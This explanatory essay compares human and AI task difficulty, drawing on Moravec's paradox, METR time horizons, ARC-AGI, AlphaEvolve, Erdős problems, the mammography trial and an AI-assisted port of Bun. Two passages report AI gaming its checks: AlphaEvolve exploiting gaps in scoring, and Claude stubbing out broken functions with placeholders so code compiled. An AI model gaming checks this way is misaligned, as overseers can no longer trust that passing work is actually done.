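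Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". It takes people effort because their brains are not especially good at it, so a machine needs less skill to match them.

Moravec's tasks are easy in that nearly everyone masters them without rare talent or formal teaching. A task can also be easy in that a trained person can do it quickly, and these two senses of "easy" lead to different forecasts.

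### Why old skills may be the hardest to match

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) agrees that the age of a skill matters but doesn't think it explains enough, because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own account, which he calls speculative, starts from how much information a genome can hold.

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each one stores a byte of what a person has learned, the total is 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil converts to 400 megabytes, though at two bits per pair it would be 750. On either figure, the brain's learned content is more than 100,000 times the size of the genome. Genes therefore can't set the strength of each connection the way training sets the values in a model. They can only specify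 the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. In AI terms, natural selection improved the network's design and training method, but each person still has to do the training.

Erdil then estimates that leading models use at least as much computation as a brain does by the age of 30, and far more data. If their learning algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms, though not for everything. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do.

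The brain's lead over AI should be greatest in skills that are both old and vital, because selection had a long time to improve them and strongly favoured the animals that had them. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species can't. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is recent, so selection has had little time to improve it. Erdil concedes that extra time would not have helped if evolution had reached the best possible design early.

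Nobody can directly measure how much selection a skill has undergone, so Erdil suggests a proxy, the gap between the median person and the best performers after equal training. Strong selection leaves little variation. Genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but they could make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. A wide gap therefore suggests that AI will automate the task sooner. People usually take the same gap as a sign that a task is hard. Erdil thinks this is why they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, which he considers the reverse of the true order.

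A need for rare talent counts against fast improvement on Wei's list, but under Erdil's proxy it is a reason to expect early automation. Erdil's proxy does not apply to tasks that merely take a long time.

One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player with any amount of training, although movement is an ancient skill. Another replied that people vary much less at walking and running, which really are that old. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine. Given 4.5 times as long to think, the same person would still lose to the best chess players. This comparison works only where extra time can make up for a lack of skill, so it would be hard to apply to surgery. It is also hard to compare people with equal training, since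 those who study mathematics for years are mostly those who were good at it to begin with.

### How Erdil's predicted order has held up

Erdil expected AI to at least partly automate these kinds of work early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and research, software engineering, and art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images. He also included much of senior management, though he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than take their jobs. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He left teachers and pharmacists out of this later group because, although they work in person, they don't need much dexterity.

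The predicted order looks right so far. An OpenAI model has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. The Yale Review mentions prizewinning art and chart-topping songs made by AI. Research is further behind. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering for two papers but did not produce research that the original authors accepted. In physical work, the best version of the AgiBot team's model failed at more than half of its tasks in unfamiliar scenes, and those tasks were much simpler than repairing a car.

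This is weaker support than it seems, because by December 2024 language models could already write useful code and solve competition problems, while no robot could do a plumber's job. Erdil was partly extending a pattern that was already visible. Wei's questions about digital work, data and metrics would also lead a forecaster to expect faster progress in software than in plumbing. To tell the explanations apart, a forecaster would need to look at AI's progress on a skill that is old and vital but also digital, with plenty of data.

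Recognising faces and speech are two such skills, and AI became good at both well before language models could do advanced mathematics. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reproduces a classification that puts face recognition and visual perception among AI's strongest abilities, with planning and logical reasoning a level below. Evolution alone does not explain this well. Erdil's full account can, because he also expects earlier automation where AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But the example suggests that enough data can make up for the advantage people gain from a very long period of evolution. Mineault and colleagues go further and attribute the unevenness of AI's abilities mainly to training data, arguing that progress stalls where examples and metrics are scarce. Robots may be behind because movement evolved so long ago, because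 recordings of it are scarce, or both.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The best evidence that human ease predicts AI performance comes from timing people who already have the relevant skills. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking out which of four files was a shell script took people three seconds, and making a program for testing financial trades run faster took eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

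Kwa and colleagues then compared these times with the success rates of AI models on the same tasks. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success. For each model, they fitted this curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for recalling references. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

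Longer tasks should be harder because they have more steps that can go wrong. If a task has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p<sup>n</sup>. A system that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Under this simple rule, a task has to become about three times as long for the chance of success to fall from 80% to 50%. Mineault and colleagues calculate that the actual figure is about five times for leading models since GPT-4 and about 25 times for people. Length is less of an obstacle for people than for models because people can notice a mistake and go back.

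The fit is close partly because the times range so widely, from one second to 30 hours. Over a narrower range, time predicts difficulty for AI much less well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They could then compare how hard each task was for AI with how long it took people.

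Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A system whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, had earlier fitted a straight line to METR's original tasks that accounted for 81% of the variation, but a line can fit well over the whole range and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

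Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result. If the chance of success depended only on human time and attempts were independent, this should have happened in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. A system with a one-hour time horizon therefore probably succeeds nearly every time on some one-hour tasks and almost never on others, rather than about half the time on each, and you can't tell which from how long the tasks take people.

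The result also depends on whose time is measured. METR gave contractors real problems from its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A manager who judges a task by how quickly an experienced colleague does it could therefore expect too much of AI. One of METR's main authors writes in a METR note (2026) that many readers overstate how precise time horizons are.

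### What human time leaves out

Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. METR's tasks include hardly any very messy work, so these findings may not apply to it.

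In May 2026, researchers at Fulcrum proposed recording several features of each task together. Their LessWrong post, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, argues that a measure used for forecasting should explain most of what makes a task hard, and that the time a task takes people probably doesn't. For example, a vague two-hour task is probably harder for AI than a clearly specified one of the same length. Test designers tend to choose clear tasks because they are easier to score, so time horizons may overstate what AI can do in ordinary work.

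The list of features includes human time, time with AI assistance, labour cost, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information people had to give the AI. No single feature is likely to be enough. In SWE-Lancer, a test of real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was a poor guide to its difficulty. The post's preferred headline measure is the combined cost of human and AI labour, partly because programmers are now reluctant to do long tasks without AI, which makes unaided human times hard to collect.

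Combined cost has a drawback as a predictor because it already reflects what AI can do. A task gets cheaper as AI improves at it, so a low cost may result from past progress rather than be a reason to expect more. The post suggests keeping separate sets of tasks priced at different dates, which would help, but the price would still combine how easy a task is for people with how easy it is for AI.

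The missing features have also been hard to find. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tries to explain why some of METR's tasks are harder or easier for AI than their length predicts. A language model rated each task on about 25 features, including whether the agent could easily check its own score and whether the task needed new ideas. For four recent models, the only feature that helped explain the differences was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and it was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

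That result is not good evidence against Wei's question about metrics, because every task in the data had automatic scoring, so the analysis could not compare checkable work with uncheckable work. Some of the unexplained difficulty may also come from the tests themselves. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates based on AI results also reflect how strict the scoring is and how familiar the task is.

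Tasks that people would find equally hard can differ in difficulty for an AI, depending on how closely they resemble its training data. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. The later questions were presumably no harder for a person, but GPT-4's training data probably included many of the earlier ones, or close copies.

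### Puzzles chosen because people can solve them

Models also fail at parts of a task that a beginner would get right. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote working code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might not manage, but the most common fault was illegal positions. A novice would have checked that the page served its purpose. Mineault and colleagues expect later models not to have this fault, but they are concerned that the next one will be hard to predict.

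The ARC-AGI tests measure a weakness of this kind systematically. Chollet released the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so they need no special training and little time. They still aren't trivial for people, whose average score is 64.2% according to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

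ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with grid puzzles that combine several rules. The organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could complete every game, though not every person necessarily completed them all. The scoring compares how many actions a system needs with how many people needed, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a system finished half the games.

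| Test | What people achieved | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64.2% on average | About 5%: GPT-4o, 2024 | 97.5%: Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved each puzzle | Low single figures, March 2025 | 77.1%: Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People completed every game | 0.5%: Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7%: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

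Between those last two scores, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. The 62.7% comes from the standard setup ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also reports 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using software that relied on OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The difference comes from the setup, not further progress. It suggests that by September much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of a long game, which most people wouldn't expect to be the hard part.

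The rule that tasks easy for people are already easy for AI failed on all three tests when they were new. But Chollet and his colleagues looked for puzzles that people could do and AI could not, so the tests don't measure how common such tasks are. A test made up only of tasks that are hard for people and easy for computers, such as ten-digit multiplication, would give the opposite result.

Wei's question is about the rate of improvement, and on that the result is more favourable to him, because AI improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test that people find easy. But ease was probably not the reason, since GPT-6 Astra also solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which demands research-level mathematics. Both tests are digital, a program can score each attempt, and a system can practise similar problems as often as the developer will pay for. These shared features explain the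 fast progress on both tests better than human ease does, since people find only ARC-AGI-3 easy.

### Measuring jaggedness

Comparing a puzzle score with a mathematics score requires a common scale. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose measuring each against the spread of human results:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

On the 2025 AIME, people averaged 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation (how much scores typically differ from the average) of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, so its z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, for a z-score of -1.02. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all tasks. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the z-scores, or 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores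 of 2.29 and 0.47. Its index was lower, at 0.91, because the weaker skill had improved more.

Morris and colleagues present these numbers only to illustrate the method, and the results depend heavily on which people the model is compared with. The AIME average comes from students who had qualified for a mathematics competition, while the puzzle average comes from a much broader group. Gemini would look far more superhuman at mathematics, and far more jagged overall, if it were compared with ordinary adults. The method also caps z-scores, for instance at 3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. A model that exceeded the cap on every task would have an index of zero, however uneven its abilities were.

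Researchers could use data of this kind to test Erdil's proxy. They would collect human scores on many tasks from people with equal training, then check whether models overtook the average person sooner on the tasks where people's scores varied most. They would have to use the original scores, because dividing by the spread of human scores makes a model's lead look smaller on those tasks.

### Comparisons within one kind of work

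A possible compromise is that human difficulty is a good guide to AI difficulty within one kind of task but a poor one between kinds. Erdil's theory gives a reason to expect this. He thinks the two are related, but that natural selection hides the connection by helping people much more with some skills than others. Two software tasks draw on similar skills, so that help should be about equal, and the task that is harder for people should usually be harder for AI too. A software task and a plumbing task draw on different skills, so their difficulty for people is a poor guide to which is harder for AI.

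Math problems that are easy for people also tend to be easy for AI, if "easy" means needing little talent. The small Qwen model in Yin and colleagues' experiments initially solved most MATH500 problems but few of the harder AIME ones. AI also tends to do better on the METR software tasks that take people less time, at least when the tasks differ widely in length.

The time a task takes people predicts AI's success much less well in office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge answers from 41 language models to 12,078 examples of text-based tasks from O\*NET. The workers considered 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. That share fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a task took people. In METR's software data, success falls from 80% to 50% when tasks take people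 only about five times as long. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, the same drop would require a task more than 100,000 times as long.

They also tested the compromise directly by analysing each family of jobs separately. In about half of the families, the success rate showed no statistically significant drop on longer tasks. The average success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69.0% figure covers only the written side of those jobs, so AI can do well at a repairer's paperwork and still be poor at repairs.

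The method may partly explain why the relationship is weak. The workers estimated how long each task took, and errors in those estimates would make time look less important than it is. GPT-4 had also screened the tasks for ones where a language model could save time, which removed many of the likely failures. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found a weak relationship between the length of a video and the difficulty of questions about it, too weak to produce a time horizon.

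The time a task takes people is probably a good guide to its difficulty for AI only when a longer task contains more steps that can go wrong. A debugging task that takes a programmer all day usually involves many decisions, and one bad decision can ruin the result. Other tasks take a long time because people read and type slowly. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of finding information in long texts, which would take most people days but which AI does quickly. A forecaster should therefore ask why a task takes people so long before using its length to make a prediction.

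How steeply success falls with task length also affects which tasks AI improves at fastest. Suppose a model's success falls as steeply as in METR's data, and its time horizon grows from one hour to four. Its success on four-hour tasks rises from about 23% to 50%. One-minute tasks gain only about 2 percentage points because the model could already do nearly all of them, and 100-hour tasks gain about 4 because most are still out of reach. In software, human time therefore helps to identify the tasks AI will improve at next, which are those somewhat longer than it can manage now. In Mertens and colleagues' office tasks, success rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year at every length from five minutes to 24 hours, so human time barely helped to predict how fast AI would improve at a task.

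## Cases where AI does more work than any person could

Some tasks are out of reach for people only because there is too much to do. For example, a radiologist can read a mammogram but not a million of them. Wei makes an exception for such tasks by asking about throughput.

### Searching with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, makes many attempts at a problem that a program can score. One of its best-known results concerns the kissing number, which is the most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, which you can test by fitting identical coins around another, and in three dimensions it is 12. The problem extends to higher dimensions, where each position is a longer list of coordinates. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), mathematicians know the exact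 answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 11, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

A proposed arrangement is easy to check. Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if the directions to their centres are at least 60 degrees apart. With 593 spheres, a computer can test all 175,528 pairs in a fraction of a second.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works like this:

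1. A person supplies a simple starting program and a scoring function.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its collection and shows it to a language model, together with other earlier programs and their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. It adds the new program to the collection if the result is promising, then returns to step 2.

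For the kissing number, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good arrangement of spheres, rather than programs that just list their positions. Each program starts from the best arrangement so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow request to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates. If a thousand programs test a million candidates each, a person checking one per second would need about 32 years to check all billion.

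AlphaEvolve contributes a large supply of ideas about how to search. Mathematicians could already use computers to test a billion candidates, but a person would have to think of each search method, write it and try it out. The search programs that do best early in an AlphaEvolve run tend to make big changes to the candidates, while those that do best later make fine adjustments.

The choice of score also matters. If the score counted only spheres in valid arrangements, 593 spheres with one tiny overlap would score no better than a useless arrangement. On a similar problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues got better and faster results with a score based on distances than they would expect from one that counted cylinders. This is some evidence that continuous reward belongs on Wei's list of properties that make a task verifiable.

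One person came very close to AI's result on the kissing number, so it isn't a pure case of throughput. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, reached 592 in dimension 11 and set new records in dimensions 10 and 14. AI agents have since raised the record in dimension 11 from 593 to 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform where they could build on one another's solutions.

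### What the experts contribute

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried 67 problems and also reported the ones where it fell short. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for, which is close to the exception Wei had in mind. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

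On one problem about inequalities, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap language model many times, for a few dollars in total. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so more attempts didn't fully make up for a weaker model.

AlphaEvolve also did much better when an expert in the problem guided it. In one experiment, it searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. Without hints, it found only fairly large sets. When the mathematicians told it that a particular smaller size was possible, it quickly came close to that size and eventually reached it.

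Experts may also have to work hard to design the check. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in the scoring. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the check tests only certain points, a program can produce one that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. A checker can therefore take a lot of work to build even if each check takes little effort. The work is worthwhile when people can reuse the checker thousands of times.

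### Counting failures as well as successes

A report of one success shows that AI can do something, but not how often it fails. Ten solved problems would be much more impressive out of 20 attempts than out of 1,000. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had produced ten new results in mathematics and computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company hadn't disclosed the number or cost of those failures.

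Epoch AI built a test that counts the failures, using problems associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for hard ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no help from people. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

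GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models tested solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but that cost $405, so it didn't count.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Including the first run, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
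|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>.

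Trying more often helped less than the overall success rate suggests. Across these 61 problems, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, about 13 problems would be expected to be solved instead of five. The successes were concentrated on two problems that Astra solved every time, so its ability mattered more there than the number of attempts. The number of attempts better explains the successes on problems 548 and 571.

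Astra might still be able to solve some of the 56 problems it failed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem would fail three times in a row 73% of the time. But more attempts are expensive. The first run cost about $10,000 per solved problem, while the total for all attempts was more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in the manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. That count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's two out of 68. In early 2026, The Decoder reported on a database in which only 1–2% of AI attempts on Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on easier ones, but that figure isn't directly comparable either.

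Requiring Lean proofs probably makes these scores too low as a measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Lean also can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem or judge whether the result matters, so a mathematician still has to do both (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

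### Reading mammograms

In breast-cancer screening, the extra work consists of separate mammograms to read, and no software can immediately check each answer. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of that reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

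The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI gave each mammogram in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

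In earlier results from the trial, AI cut reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The procedure would save about that much if one woman in ten scored 10, because the average number of readings would fall from 2 to 1.1. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers without more false alarms.

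Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit, and so the final results focused on interval cancers. These are cancers that a screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. With AI, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women, which press reports describe as 12% lower than with standard reading.

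The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of about 11. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between two equally good methods. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse than standard screening, and the results are good evidence for that but much weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

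The increase in throughput is also modest. The AI assessed every mammogram in its group, but a radiologist still read each one. A hospital with the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce, but it is far below the thousandfold increases possible in searches whose results can be checked automatically.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. It was originally written in the programming language Zig and had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that a small team would have needed a year to do the work, which copies of Claude did in 11 days in May 2026.

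Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. None of the code worked at first, and after reorganising it, they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix.

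They could fix so many errors because Bun already had good automatic checks. Its test suite contains about a million checks and is written in a separate language, so it works equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. In the two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

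The new version added more than a million lines of code, too many for a person to check by reading. At five seconds per line, reading them would take about 35 forty-hour weeks. Sumner instead read samples of the agents' output, looked for recurring problems and changed their instructions. For instance, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some broken functions with empty placeholders. This made the code compile without fixing the functions, much like reward hacking in training. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

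The new version is in real use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy. That shows the port was good enough to release, but not whether it has fewer serious bugs than the original. Sumner also had early access to the model and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Most importantly, this is one project with unusually good tests, and people whose attempts failed have less reason to write about them, so the Bun port can't show how often a similar project would succeed.

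### When people have to do the checking

If people have to check every result, their speed limits the benefit of producing more. Suppose that one part of a job takes a share w of the total time, and AI makes that part s times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − w + w ÷ s)

If writing takes 80% of the time and checking takes 20%, even instant writing makes the job only five times as fast. If checking takes half the time, the job can become at most twice as fast. The gain could be smaller still, because AI's work may take longer to check than a colleague's.

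Ordinary software development seems to have a limit of this kind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Those figures would fit the formula if coding had previously taken about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing problems that users report. This is a rough illustration because 180% is the top of the range and developers may use the extra code for things other than releases. Still, a forecast based on growth in coding activity would have greatly overestimated growth in releases.

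The Bun port mostly avoided this limit because the old version already defined what the new one should do. A team building a new product has no old version to check against, so someone has to decide whether each feature is right. Extra code that nobody has time to assess therefore shouldn't count towards a "yes" on throughput.

Breast cancer screening shows that high throughput can help even when each result takes a long time to check. The MASAI trial measured how often the whole process failed, so hospitals don't need to wait two years to confirm each woman's result before acting on it. Relying on a measured error rate works for repetitive tasks where new cases resemble those in the trial and people can accept some errors. It would be much less useful for a mathematical proof, because a low average error rate doesn't show that a particular proof is right.

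Checking a process this way is too slow to help much with improving it. Sumner could run Bun's tests several times a day and change his instructions the same afternoon. A developer who changes a screening system can quickly test it on old mammograms, but has to wait about two years to learn how many cancers it misses in practice.

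## How fast scores have risen on different kinds of task

The Bun port and the new sphere arrangements show what AI can do, but measuring how fast it is improving requires at least two results on the same scale. With enough such results, a forecaster can check whether AI improved faster on the tasks that rate well on Wei's questions. Tests of mathematics, office work and driving use different scales, however, so their rates of improvement are hard to compare.

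### Time horizons in different domains

METR's time horizon is one possible common scale, because people can be timed on almost any task. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, METR applied the measure to existing tests of science questions, competition mathematics, programming, computer use, video and driving.

For many of these tests, METR had only a model's published overall score, not its result on each task. It assumed the usual S-shaped relationship between task length and success, then looked for the time horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half of a test's tasks take people one minute and the other half take 16. A score of 50% then implies a horizon of four minutes, which is two doublings from each group. Driving doesn't divide easily into tasks, so METR used data on how long Tesla's driver-assistance system ran before the driver took over.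 If takeovers happen at a constant rate, one every T minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e<sup>−t/T</sup>. That chance falls to 50% at about 0.69T.

| Domain | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
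| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable with the others | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | More than half right on hour-long videos | Not meaningful |

Computer use was far behind programming but improving at about the same rate. If both horizons double every four months, one that is 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or roughly two years, and that lag stays the same as long as the rates match. Driving falls further behind every year, because its horizon grew only about 1.5-fold a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

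This result doesn't fit well with Wei's list, which is supposed to predict rates of improvement. Computer use is digital and easy for people, and a program can usually check whether the right file has changed. Its main disadvantage is a shortage of data, since the web contains a vast amount of code but few recordings of people's clicks. If that explains the gap, the shortage put computer use behind but didn't slow its rate of improvement. Only the physical task improved at a clearly different rate, and one company's driving system is weak evidence about physical work in general. METR also warned that the result for any single test was noisy. It still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, according to its tracking page.

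*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The previous version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, had the same weakness, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

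### Scores for four groups of tasks

Most tests report a percentage instead of a time horizon, and percentages are hard to compare. A score rises slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, quickly while many are just within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. A gain of ten points therefore means something different at 50% than at 85%. Converting scores to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, partly corrects for this. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, and a score of 90% gives odds of 9.

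FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is the clearest example of a digital test with automatic scoring. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score rose from about 5% when the test launched in July 2025 to 97.6%, by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared Tier 4 saturated.

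The two scores come from different versions. The launch version had 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, after corrections for errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the launch score on the rest would have been only about 9%.

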